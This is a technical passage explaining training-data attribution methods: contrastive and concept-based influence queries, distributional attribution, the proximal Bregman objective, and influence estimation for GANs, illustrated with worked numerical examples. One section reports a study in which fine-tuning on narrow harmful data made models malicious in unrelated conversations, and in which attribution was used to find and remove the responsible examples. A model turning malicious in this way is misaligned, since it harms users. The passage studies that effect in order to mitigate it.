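Suppose a model gives the wrong answer probability 0.6 and the right one 0.1. Removing document A lowers the wrong answer's probability to 0.4 and leaves the right one's at 0.1. Removing document B lowers the wrong answer's probability to 0.45 and raises the right one's to 0.25. The log-probability of the wrong answer falls by 0.41 for A and 0.29 for B, so A ranks first. The contrastive query, which is the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, falls by 0.41 for A and 1.20 for B, so B ranks first.

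Ladhak and colleagues tested the idea on news summaries in which they had planted errors, such as replacing "England" with "China". TracIn found the errors less reliably than BM25, the word-matching formula. Their method reached a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On real New York Times summaries, removing the examples it flagged and retraining cut invented names by 70%, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Besides using the contrast, the method replaced gradient products with measured changes in loss and trained a classifier on the resulting scores, so the contrast accounts for only part of the improvement.

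The contrastive query explains why the model assigns a higher probability to one text than to the other, but not why either text is probable at all. Comparing the output with a different correction can change the ranking of training examples.

### The strength of a concept

People who worry about flattery or malice in a chatbot are rarely interested in one sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the text with a quantity inside the network. Each layer represents its input as a vector of activations $a_\theta(x)$. Researchers can look for a direction $v$ that tracks a trait, for example by training a simple classifier on the activations. The query is then how far the activations point in that direction:

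$$f(\theta) = v^\top a_\theta(x).$$

The rest of the influence function stays the same.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on datasets of bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and faulty arithmetic, each mixed half and half with harmless examples. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed the most influential ones and trained again. They then had another language model score how "evil" the answers were. Removing the examples selected by Concept Influence lowered this score more than removing those selected by ordinary influence functions.

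One query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary influence function pointed to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the concept query, because the judge scored the same trait that the vector was meant to capture. It is good evidence for matching the query to the behaviour of interest, but weaker evidence that concept vectors are better in general. On a set of real assistant conversations, the best method was a much simpler filter that scores each example by how strongly it activates the vector. The filter uses no gradients and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest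 gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on all of them, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. However, the filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where the harmful examples don't look malicious.

A concept query requires someone to choose the concept in advance and find a vector that represents it well. If malice also affects the output through other directions in the network, the score misses the training examples responsible for that part of the effect. The score also doesn't explain how the concept led to these particular words.

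### Why a late token does not stand for the response

When a language model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", its own earlier words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", although the meaning of "noir" comes from "black".

Nguyen measured this effect with short answers to 120 factual questions. When both the prompt and the previously generated words could receive credit for the next token, the generated words received 29% of it and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered. Allowing only the prompt to receive credit also changed how its words ranked, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

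These figures concern attribution to inputs, but the same mistake is possible in attribution to training data. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, which is famous for its opera house. A query on "opera" treats the earlier words as given, so it will probably find pages about Sydney's landmarks, which may have nothing to do with why the model named the wrong capital.

The log-probability of the whole response includes a term for "Sydney", but it is still computed for a fixed response. *DeltaTrace* (2026), another method for attributing outputs to inputs, for example, hides parts of the prompt and rescores the stored response without changing any of its tokens. This measures how strongly the prompt supports that response. Finding out what the model would have written instead requires generating a new response.

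### How a small shift changes a long text

Generating new responses introduces chance, and a small change in the probabilities can have a large effect on a long text. Suppose that removing a document from the training data shifts every next-token distribution by a total variation distance of 0.002, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. To separate the document's effect from chance, we can match the random draws so that the models with and without the document choose the same token as often as possible. They then choose different tokens in 0.2% of draws.

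Over a response of 500 tokens, the probability of at least one difference is

$$1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 0.63.$$

For a 50-token answer, the chance that at least one token differs is just under 10%. Once a token differs, the two models have different contexts, so the figure of 0.002 no longer applies and the texts can diverge completely.

The log-probability of the original text might barely change even when removing a document often changes what the model writes. Suppose the model has two equally likely options at every position, and removing the document lowers one from 0.5 to 0.498 and raises the other to 0.502. The log-probability of the chosen token then changes by about 0.004, up or down depending on which option it was. Over 500 tokens, most of these changes cancel, leaving a typical total change of about 0.09. By this measure the document looks almost irrelevant to the original text,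 even though the model would have written something different in 63% of matched draws.

Removing a document from a language model's training data may change the wording of an output, such as "big" to "large", without changing its claims. A different output therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the document was important. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) includes separate tests for whether the exact words and the claims would stay the same without a source. If the model's outputs are random, either test needs many samples.

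We can turn the second test into a differentiable query. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response makes the claim and 0 if it does not. The query is the probability that the model makes the claim in any wording, and its gradient is an average over possible responses:

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[g(y)\right], \qquad \nabla f(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[g(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

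Explaining the probability that a language model makes a given claim requires sampling responses, checking each one for the claim and combining the gradients. This takes a lot of computation when the claim is rare, but it is closest to what most people mean when they ask why a model says something. Removing one document may not change this probability if others support the same claim. For a GAN, the counterpart is a quality score for a whole set of images.

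### One training run or many

The definition of the leave-one-out effect must also specify how to handle randomness in training. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models.

One counterfactual keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data, but gives the instance zero weight wherever it appears. The result describes a single training run, which is what matters to an artist or a newspaper with a complaint about a released model. Unrolling methods such as MAGIC estimate this effect by following the recorded training steps. The other counterfactual averages over many runs with and without the instance. This suits a developer deciding what to include in the next training set, since nobody knows in advance how the next run will turn out.

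Averaging over training runs can hide a large effect. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, every run produces a model that makes a false claim with probability 0.5. Without the document, half the runs produce models that make the claim with probability 0.1, and the other half with probability 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, although removing the document changes the probability by 0.4 in every run.

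Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore compare whole distributions. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query over training runs on the dataset $D$, and $P_{D\setminus z}$ the distribution without the instance $z$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

$$\Delta\left(P_D,\,P_{D\setminus z}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of how the two differ. It can be the difference in means, the increase in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, these are 0, 0.16 and 0.4.

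They found such cases in small experiments. When they fitted a curve to a few dozen points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. For a network trained on images of handwritten digits, they predicted which examples' removal would make its results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

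Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this view to defend influence functions, which researchers had often judged broken because the estimates matched leave-one-out retraining poorly. Removing one instance from a large dataset changes the distribution of results across training runs only slightly, and the result of any single run also depends on chance. For example, suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, and removing a document shifts its mean by 0.001. It would take about 80,000 independent runs with the document and 80,000 without it to make that shift twice its standard error. A comparison based on one run each would be mostly noise, even if the influence estimate were perfect.

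They also prove a link between the two ways of estimating an effect without retraining. Unrolling tracks, step by step, how the parameters would respond to a small change in the weight of $z$. If the step sizes shrink appropriately and the run settles quickly enough into a local minimum, this response converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. Unlike the classical derivation, this result allows the loss to have many minima. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions barely affected the query. Under these conditions, adding the influence function's shift to many trained models gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce.

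The result depends on training long enough to settle, which is unusual for large language models.

### What the influence function estimates when training stops early

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which arise because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line and the software only approximates the inverse Hessian. In neural networks, these two were much smaller than the other three, which arise because influence estimates and retraining correspond to different counterfactuals.

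- Retraining begins from the original starting parameters, whereas the influence function works from the finished model.
- Damping, the constant that makes the Hessian invertible, acts as a penalty on moving the parameters.
- If training stopped early, retraining to an optimum adds the effect of more training to the effect of removing the instance.

Fitting a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows why the last of these matters. Suppose training stops at $\theta = 2$, short of the optimum of 3. If it then continues without the 6, the new optimum is 2 and the estimate stays where it is. More training on all four numbers would have raised the estimate by 1, and removing the 6 lowers it by 1, so the two effects cancel and the 6 seems to have had no effect.

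Bae and colleagues define a different objective, for which the finished model is already optimal whether or not training had converged. Write $\theta^s$ for its parameters, $h_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on that instance as a function of the output. The proximal Bregman objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\left(h_\theta(x_i),\,h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\right) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

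with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removing $z$. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. The second takes away the pressure to fit $z$. The third, with damping strength $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to where they were.

$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

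With the slope subtracted, further training alone no longer lowers the objective. For half the squared error, $D_i$ is $\frac{1}{2}(u-u^s)^2$, and the original target drops out. In the example, with $\lambda = 0$, the objective becomes $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2 - \frac{1}{8}(\theta-6)^2$, which has its minimum at $\frac{2}{3}$. Removing the 6 now lowers the estimate by 1.33, which again shows that the 6 was pulling the estimate up.

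For small $\epsilon$, the solution moves by

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. For the usual losses $G$ never has negative curvature, so adding a positive $\lambda$ guarantees that the inverse exists. This is the formula that Grosse and colleagues used for language models.

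Bae and colleagues removed 20 random images, one at a time, from the training data of networks trained on handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss under three counterfactuals.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the finished model | Proximal Bregman objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
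| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The rank correlations with the proximal Bregman objective were lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Bae and colleagues also trained a small two-layer language model, for which stopping early contributed most to the gap between influence estimates and retraining.

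As Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue, noise could explain part of the poor match with retraining, since each removal was followed by only one run. But averaging over more runs would not remove the effect of extra training, so both explanations could be true.

Some researchers now use the proximal Bregman objective as the standard of accuracy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates for groups of instances with this objective instead of with retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this objective. That is true of the slope at $\epsilon = 0$, but the formula's estimate for a full removal can still differ from the objective's result. In the example, the formula gives a change of −1 and the objective gives −1.33. Bae and colleagues found that this error grew sharply as they removed more instances.

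Agreement with the proximal Bregman objective shows that the calculation is accurate, but the objective may still be the wrong counterfactual for the question. Grosse and colleagues expect the objective to miss cases where training reorganises a network's internal representations, because it keeps the new model close to the old one. If a book helped a language model learn a general skill early on, the book's influence score at the end of training could be small, even if a model trained without the book would never have learned the skill.

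## Tracing a training image through a GAN

The influence function starts from the gradient of one instance's loss with respect to the parameters of the model that produced the output. For a GAN's generator, that gradient is zero for every real image. In *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) therefore derived an estimator that follows an image's effect through the discriminator. They also needed a new query, because a GAN's losses do not measure the quality of its images.

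### Why gradient products give the generator nothing

Write $\varphi$ for the generator's parameters and $\psi$ for the discriminator's. With $n$ real images $x_i$ and random latent variables $u$, most GAN objectives have the form

$$V(\varphi,\psi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(D_\psi(x_i)\right) + \mathbb E_u\left[g\left(D_\psi(G_\varphi(u))\right)\right] + R(\varphi,\psi).$$

The discriminator raises $V$ and the generator lowers it. The original GAN uses $f(r)=\log r$ and $g(r)=\log(1-r)$ for a rating $r$. The Wasserstein GAN, a later variant whose ratings can be any number, uses $f(r)=r$ and $g(r)=-r$. $R$ is an optional penalty on the parameters.

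The term $f(D_\psi(x_j))$ for a real image $x_j$ does not contain $\varphi$. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, compares the generator to an art forger who learns only from an expert's reactions.

If we list the generator's parameters before the discriminator's, a query about the generated picture has the gradient $(\nabla_\varphi E,\,0)$, and the training image's term has the gradient $(0,\,\nabla_\psi f)$. TracIn computes its score from the dot product of these gradients, which is zero for every training image at every checkpoint, so TracIn cannot rank the images.

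A query that also depends on $\psi$, such as the discriminator's rating of the generated picture, gives a nonzero product. But that product estimates how the real image changed the rating of a fixed picture, not how it changed the picture itself. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) concludes that estimating influence in GANs requires second derivatives, which TracIn leaves out to save time.

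### A GAN with two parameters

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 can also serve as training data for a very small GAN. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs the number $\varphi$. The discriminator gives any number $x$ the rating $\psi x$, so a positive $\psi$ favours large numbers. With the Wasserstein objective and a small penalty on both parameters,

$$V(\varphi,\psi) = \psi(3-\varphi) + \frac{\varphi^2}{4} - \frac{\psi^2}{4},$$

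where 3 is the mean of the data. When the generator's output is too small, the discriminator raises $\psi$, and a higher $\psi$ pushes the output up.

Both derivatives are zero when $\psi = \varphi/2$ and $3-\varphi = \psi/2$, which gives $\varphi = 2.4$ and $\psi = 1.2$. At this point, neither side can improve its position. The penalty keeps the generator below the mean of 3.

Removing the 6 takes $6\psi/4$ out of $V$, which changes the 3 in the formula to $(1+2+3)/4 = 1.5$. The new equilibrium is $\varphi = 1.2$ and $\psi = 0.6$, so the generator's output falls by 1.2. TracIn would give a score of 0, the dot product of the query's gradient $(1, 0)$ and the instance's gradient $(0, 1.5)$.

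### Following the image through the training steps

The estimator from 2021 compares the recorded training run with a run from the same starting point that lacks the image. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara had done this for ordinary networks in 2019. Terashita and colleagues extended their method by treating both networks' parameters as a single vector $\theta = (\varphi,\psi)$. In the simplest version, both networks update at the same time and use all the images:

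$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,v(\theta_t), \qquad v(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix}\nabla_\varphi V\\ -\nabla_\psi V\end{pmatrix}.$$

The minus sign in the lower half is there because the discriminator climbs while the generator descends.

Removing $x_j$ subtracts $\frac{1}{n}f(D_\psi(x_j))$ from $V$. This adds a vector $d$ to the joint gradient, and $d$ has nothing in the generator's half:

$$d(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \nabla_\psi f(D_\psi(x_j))\end{pmatrix}.$$

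Let $\delta_t$ be the parameters of the run without the image minus those of the run with it. Both runs start from the same point, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\left[v(\theta_t+\delta_t) + d(\theta_t+\delta_t) - v(\theta_t)\right].$$

As long as $\delta_t$ is small, we can replace the change in $v$ with a straight-line approximation and evaluate $d$ at the recorded parameters:

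$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta J_t)\,\delta_t - \eta\,d(\theta_t).$$

$J_t$ is the Jacobian of the joint gradient at step $t$, the matrix that shows how each entry of $v$ changes with each parameter:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{\varphi\varphi}V & B\\ -B^\top & -\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}V\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \nabla^2_{\varphi\psi}V.$$

For a single network with one loss, $J$ would be the Hessian. In a GAN, $J$ is not symmetric, because one network minimizes $V$ while the other maximizes it.

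The off-diagonal block $B$ carries the image's effect to the generator. If we split $\delta$ into the generator's part $\alpha$ and the discriminator's part $\beta$, the recursion becomes

$$\alpha_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta\nabla^2_{\varphi\varphi}V)\,\alpha_t - \eta B\beta_t,$$

$$\beta_{t+1} \approx (I+\eta\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}V)\,\beta_t + \eta B^\top\alpha_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\nabla_\psi f(D_\psi(x_j)).$$

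Removing the image first changes the discriminator. One step later, $B$ maps that change to a change in the generator, and $B^\top$ then maps the generator's change to a further change in the discriminator.

In the small GAN, $B = -1$. With a step size of 0.1, the recursion is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = 0.95\,\alpha_t + 0.1\,\beta_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = 0.95\,\beta_t - 0.1\,\alpha_t - 0.15.$$

| Training steps | Change in the generator | Change in the discriminator |
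|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.015 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.044 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| 30 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| 100 | −1.21 | −0.59 |

These values are exact because all the gradients here are linear in the parameters. The changes overshoot before they settle at −1.2 and −0.6, so the 6 has a larger effect on a model trained for only 30 steps than on one trained to convergence.

### One backward pass for all images

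Running this recursion separately for each of 50,000 images would take far too long. The estimator therefore runs it backwards from the query. Let $E$ be the quantity to explain, and start at the last step with $q = (\nabla_\varphi E,\,0)$. For each step $t$, from last to first, the calculation

1. adds $-\eta\,q^\top d(\theta_t)$ to the score of each image, and
2. replaces $q$ with $q - \eta J_t^\top q$.

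The vector $q$ does not depend on which image is missing, so one pass scores them all.

If the query is the generator's output in the small GAN, $q$ starts as $(1, 0)$ and the last step contributes nothing to the score of the 6. Going back one step turns $q$ into $(0.95, 0.1)$, and the contribution is $0.1 \times (-0.15) = -0.015$. This matches the change of −0.015 that the table gives for two steps of training.

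The software computes only the product $J^\top q$, which is the gradient of the single number $v(\theta)^\top q$ with $q$ held fixed. It never has to build $J$, which would have $10^{14}$ entries for a GAN with ten million parameters. Storage is the greater burden, because the backward pass uses the parameters from every training step. At four bytes each, ten million parameters over 10,000 steps take up 400 gigabytes.

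Real training differs from this simple version. With small batches, an image contributes only at the steps whose batch contained it. If training updates the networks alternately, the estimator sets the step size to zero for the network that is not being updated. In many GANs, the two networks' losses are not exact opposites, so each row of $J$ comes from the corresponding network's own loss.

The 2021 version worked only for plain gradient descent. In 2025, Terashita and colleagues extended it to RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and to generators whose final parameters are an average over many steps. For RMSProp, they ignored the missing image's effect on the running average. Including it would have required more computation.

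### Differentiating the equilibrium

Their 2025 paper adds an estimator that needs only the finished model. It asks how far the equilibrium moves when the image disappears. Suppose we remove a fraction $\epsilon$ of the image's term. At the new equilibrium the joint gradient is zero again:

$$v(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,d(\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $J\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + d = 0$. Extending this slope to $\epsilon = 1$ gives the estimated effect of removing the whole image:

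$$\delta \approx -J^{-1}d(\theta^*).$$

This is the influence function with the Jacobian of the joint gradient in place of the Hessian. To see what the inverse does, write $A = \nabla^2_{\varphi\varphi}V$ and $C = -\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}V$ and solve for the generator's part:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(A + BC^{-1}B^\top\right)^{-1}B\,C^{-1}\,\nabla_\psi f(D_\psi(x_j)).$$

In the small GAN, $A = C = \frac{1}{2}$ and $B = -1$, and the gradient divided by $n$ is $6/4 = 1.5$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives 3, which is how far $\psi$ would fall if the generator were held fixed. Multiplying by $B$ then gives a push of −3 on the generator. The bracket, $\frac{1}{2} + 2 = 2.5$, measures the resistance to that push, most of which comes from the discriminator adjusting as the generator moves. Dividing the push by the resistance gives the exact change, $-3/2.5 = -1.2$.

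Deleting the off-diagonal blocks sets $B$ to zero. The formula then gives no change in the generator and a change of −3 instead of −0.6 in the discriminator. Applying an ordinary influence function to each network separately produces the same error.

For large networks, the estimator replaces the inverse with a sum of $M$ terms:

$$\delta \approx -\eta\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}(I-\eta J)^m\,d(\theta_T).$$

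In the small GAN, $J$ and $d$ never change, so $M$ terms give the same numbers in the table as $M$ training steps. In a real GAN, $J$ and $d$ change during training. Following the steps uses their recorded values, whereas the equilibrium estimator uses only their final values.

Terashita and colleagues call the two methods iterative differentiation (ITD) and approximate implicit differentiation (AID).

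| | Following the steps (ITD) | Differentiating the equilibrium (AID) |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The effect on this training run | The shift of the equilibrium |
| Assumptions for using it | Differentiable updates | A stable equilibrium and an invertible $J$ |
| What it needs from training | The parameters at every step | The final parameters |
| Time for $T$ steps, $M$ terms and $p$ parameters | Proportional to $Tp$ | Proportional to $Mp$ |
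| Memory | Proportional to $Tp$ | Proportional to $p$ |
| Smallest error bound | After few steps | After many steps |

The stability assumption is that near the equilibrium, all eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $J$, $\frac{1}{2}(J+J^\top)$, are above some positive $\mu$. The off-diagonal blocks cancel in this sum, so the condition applies to each network separately. $V$ must curve upward in the generator's parameters and downward in the discriminator's. If the assumption holds and the step size is below $2\mu/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which $J$ stretches any vector, training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. In the small GAN, $\mu = \frac{1}{2}$ and $\lambda^2 = 1.25$, so any step size below 0.8 works.

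An ordinary influence function requires fewer assumptions than one for a GAN. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the loss doesn't have to be convex, because the derivation works at any strict local minimum and predicts how that minimum moves. Gradient descent with small steps also converges to such a minimum if it starts close enough. GAN training, by contrast, may never reach the equilibrium, even if $J$ is invertible there and the formula for the equilibrium's shift is therefore valid.

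### What counts as removing an image

Removing the 6 from the small GAN left the divisor at 4, although only three numbers remained. Both papers define the counterfactual this way. For a classifier at its optimum, the choice makes no difference, since dividing the whole loss by $n-1$ instead of $n$ does not move its minimum. In a GAN, the divisor applies only to the part of $V$ that contains the real images, so keeping it at $n$ after removing an image gives real images slightly less total weight relative to generated ones.

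The table shows how removing each number changes the generator's output in the two cases.

| Number removed | Divisor stays at 4 | Divisor becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.53 |
| 2 | −0.40 | +0.27 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.20 | −0.80 |

If the divisor stays the same, even removing the 1 lowers the output, although the remaining numbers have a higher mean. This is because removing the 1 has the same effect as replacing it with a 0.

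More data does not remove this discrepancy, because the shared part of the scores shrinks at the same rate as the scores. To first order, subtracting the average score from every score and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ converts the first version into the second. Here the average is −0.6, so a score of −1.2 becomes $(-1.2+0.6)\times\frac{4}{3} = -0.8$. The correction preserves the ranking but can change the signs, which Terashita and colleagues use to decide whether an image is harmful.

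### From parameters to picture quality

The original GAN's loss is a poor query because it depends on the discriminator as well as on the pictures. The loss is the same whenever the discriminator rates every picture 0.5. The best possible discriminator does this when the generator is perfect, but an untrained discriminator can do it even when the pictures are pure noise.

Terashita and colleagues replace the loss with a measure that researchers already use to evaluate GANs. Let $E$ be a score for a set of generated pictures. The influence of image $x_j$ on this score is

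$$\Delta E_{-j} = E\left(\{G_{\varphi_{-j}}(u_i)\}\right) - E\left(\{G_{\varphi}(u_i)\}\right),$$

where $\varphi_{-j}$ are the generator's parameters after training without $x_j$. Both sets use the same latent variables $u_i$, which are independent of those used in training. The estimate is $\nabla_\varphi E^\top\alpha$, where $\alpha$ comes from either estimator. The gradient of $E$ passes through each generated picture to the generator's parameters, so $E$ must be differentiable with respect to the pictures.

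The Inception score uses a separate classifier that assigns each picture $x$ a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for every class $y$. Write $p(y)$ for the average of these probabilities over all generated pictures. Then

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y\mid x_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right)\right),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from the other. If the classifier is certain about every picture and the pictures are spread evenly over ten digits, the score is 10. If all the pictures show the same digit, it is 1. A generator that repeats one perfect picture of each digit also gets 10, so the score does not detect a lack of variety within a class.

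The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated pictures with real ones. A classifier turns every picture into a vector of features, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the real and generated vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

An image is harmful if removing it would lower the FID, where a lower distance is better, or raise the Inception score. "Harmful" refers only to what the chosen score measures. Terashita and colleagues point out that an image may harm the diversity of the output without harming its sharpness.

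Using the gradient of the score reintroduces the straight-line error of ordinary influence functions. Suppose that held-out data for the small GAN has a mean of 2, and let $E = (\varphi-2)^2$, which is the FID without the spread. At $\varphi = 2.4$ the score is 0.16 and its slope is 0.8, so the estimated influence of the 6 is $0.8\times(-1.2) = -0.96$, which suggests that the 6 is harmful. But removing it actually changes the score to $(1.2-2)^2 = 0.64$, which is worse by 0.48, because the output moves past 2 and ends up further from it.

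Removing one image among tens of thousands rarely changes the generator that much, but removing thousands at once can, even if each image's score is accurate.

The same calculation works for a single picture if $E$ is a differentiable property of $G_\varphi(u)$ for one fixed $u$. It then compares the two generators' outputs for the same noise. This can be misleading, because a generator trained without the image may produce nearly the same picture from different noise.

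### When the effect of one image keeps growing

The two squared terms in the small GAN's objective have so far kept training stable. Without them, $V = \psi(3-\varphi)$ and the equilibrium is $\varphi = 3$, $\psi = 0$. Removing the 6 moves the equilibrium to $\varphi = 1.5$. $J$ is still invertible, so the equilibrium formula gives the correct shift of −1.5.

But training no longer goes there. The Jacobian and the matrix that the recursion applies at every step are now

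$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I-\eta J = \begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\\-\eta&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix rotates every vector and stretches it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With a step size of 0.1, any error grows over 1,000 steps by a factor of

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145.$$

The effect of the 6 grows in the same way. After 1,000 steps, $\varphi$ is about 140 higher in the run without the 6 than in the run with it. After another 32 steps, it is about 176 lower. The recursion computes these leave-one-out effects exactly, but their size and sign depend almost entirely on when training stopped.

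*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses nearly the same model, with a single data point at 0, and derives this growth factor. With infinitely small steps, the parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The paper also proves that a Wasserstein GAN generally fails to converge in this case, even if the networks take turns, as long as the step size and the number of discriminator updates per generator update are fixed. Taking turns helps somewhat. With one update each, the errors in the small GAN no longer grow, but they do not die out.

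Larger GANs can have the same problem. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) traces poor convergence to eigenvalues of the Jacobian with zero real part or a large imaginary part. In the small GAN, the squared terms change the eigenvalues from $\pm i$ to $\frac{1}{2}\pm i$. The real part makes differences shrink, and the imaginary part makes them rotate.

### What the error bounds guarantee

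In a real GAN, the recursion also makes errors of its own, since $J$ and $d$ change as the parameters move. Terashita and colleagues derive a bound on these errors. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which $I-\eta J$ can stretch a vector at any parameters, $a$ the largest size of $d$, $b$ a limit on how fast $d$ changes with the parameters, and $c$ a limit on how fast $J$ changes. If $\sigma > 1$, the error after $T$ steps is at most

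$$\frac{\eta^2ab}{(\sigma-1)^2}\,T\sigma^T + \frac{\eta^3a^2c}{(\sigma-1)^3}\,\sigma^{2T-1}.$$

For the small GAN without squared terms, $b$ and $c$ are zero, so the bound is zero and the estimate is exact. In a network with the same $\sigma$ but nonzero $b$ and $c$, 1,000 steps would make $\sigma^T$ about 145 and $\sigma^{2T-1}$ about 21,000. The bound is a worst case, and real errors can be much smaller, but its growth with the number of steps explains why following only the last part of a training run can be safer than following all of it.

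If training starts near a stable equilibrium, $\sigma$ is below 1 in that neighbourhood and the bound levels off at a constant. Terashita and colleagues write that a smaller step size can make this constant arbitrarily small. That seems wrong, because the constant depends on $\eta/(1-\sigma)$, and $1-\sigma$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$. In the stable version of the small GAN, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this ratio only from 2.23 to 2.02.

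More data does help. Both $a$ and $b$ are proportional to $1/n$, so the constant falls as $1/n^2$, while the effect of a single image falls only as $1/n$.

The error bound for the equilibrium estimator has two parts. One comes from the distance between the final parameters and the equilibrium, and shrinks with more training steps. The other comes from the terms missing from the sum, and shrinks with a larger $M$. After a short run, however, a large $M$ can make the estimate worse. After ten training steps in the small GAN, removing the 6 changes the output by −0.49. The estimator gives this value with ten terms, but with a thousand it gives −1.2, the effect on a model that has finished training.

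### Damping, and a penalty during training

When the recursion diverges, Terashita and colleagues replace $J$ with $J+\gamma I$, using $\gamma = 0.1$ in some of their tests. For the small GAN without squared terms, trained with a step size of 0.1, this value of $\gamma$ lowers the stretching factor from about 1.005 to 0.995 per step. Over 1,000 steps, errors now shrink by about the same factor as they grew before. The estimated effect of the 6 settles at −1.485, close to the true shift of the equilibrium, −1.5.

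That number does not describe the training run, in which the effect after 1,000 steps was about +140. Damping changes the Jacobian in the same way as penalizing the size of each network's parameters. With $\gamma = \frac{1}{2}$, it restores exactly the two squared terms, and the estimate becomes −1.2. If the actual training had no such penalty, the estimate describes a different GAN from the one that was trained. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on language models, cites Bae and colleagues for the same objection to the standard ways of making a Hessian invertible.

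Stabilising the training itself is better. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) studies a similar one-point GAN with a newer objective. Its training cycles without converging when unregularised, but a penalty on the discriminator's gradients makes it converge locally if the learning rate is small enough.

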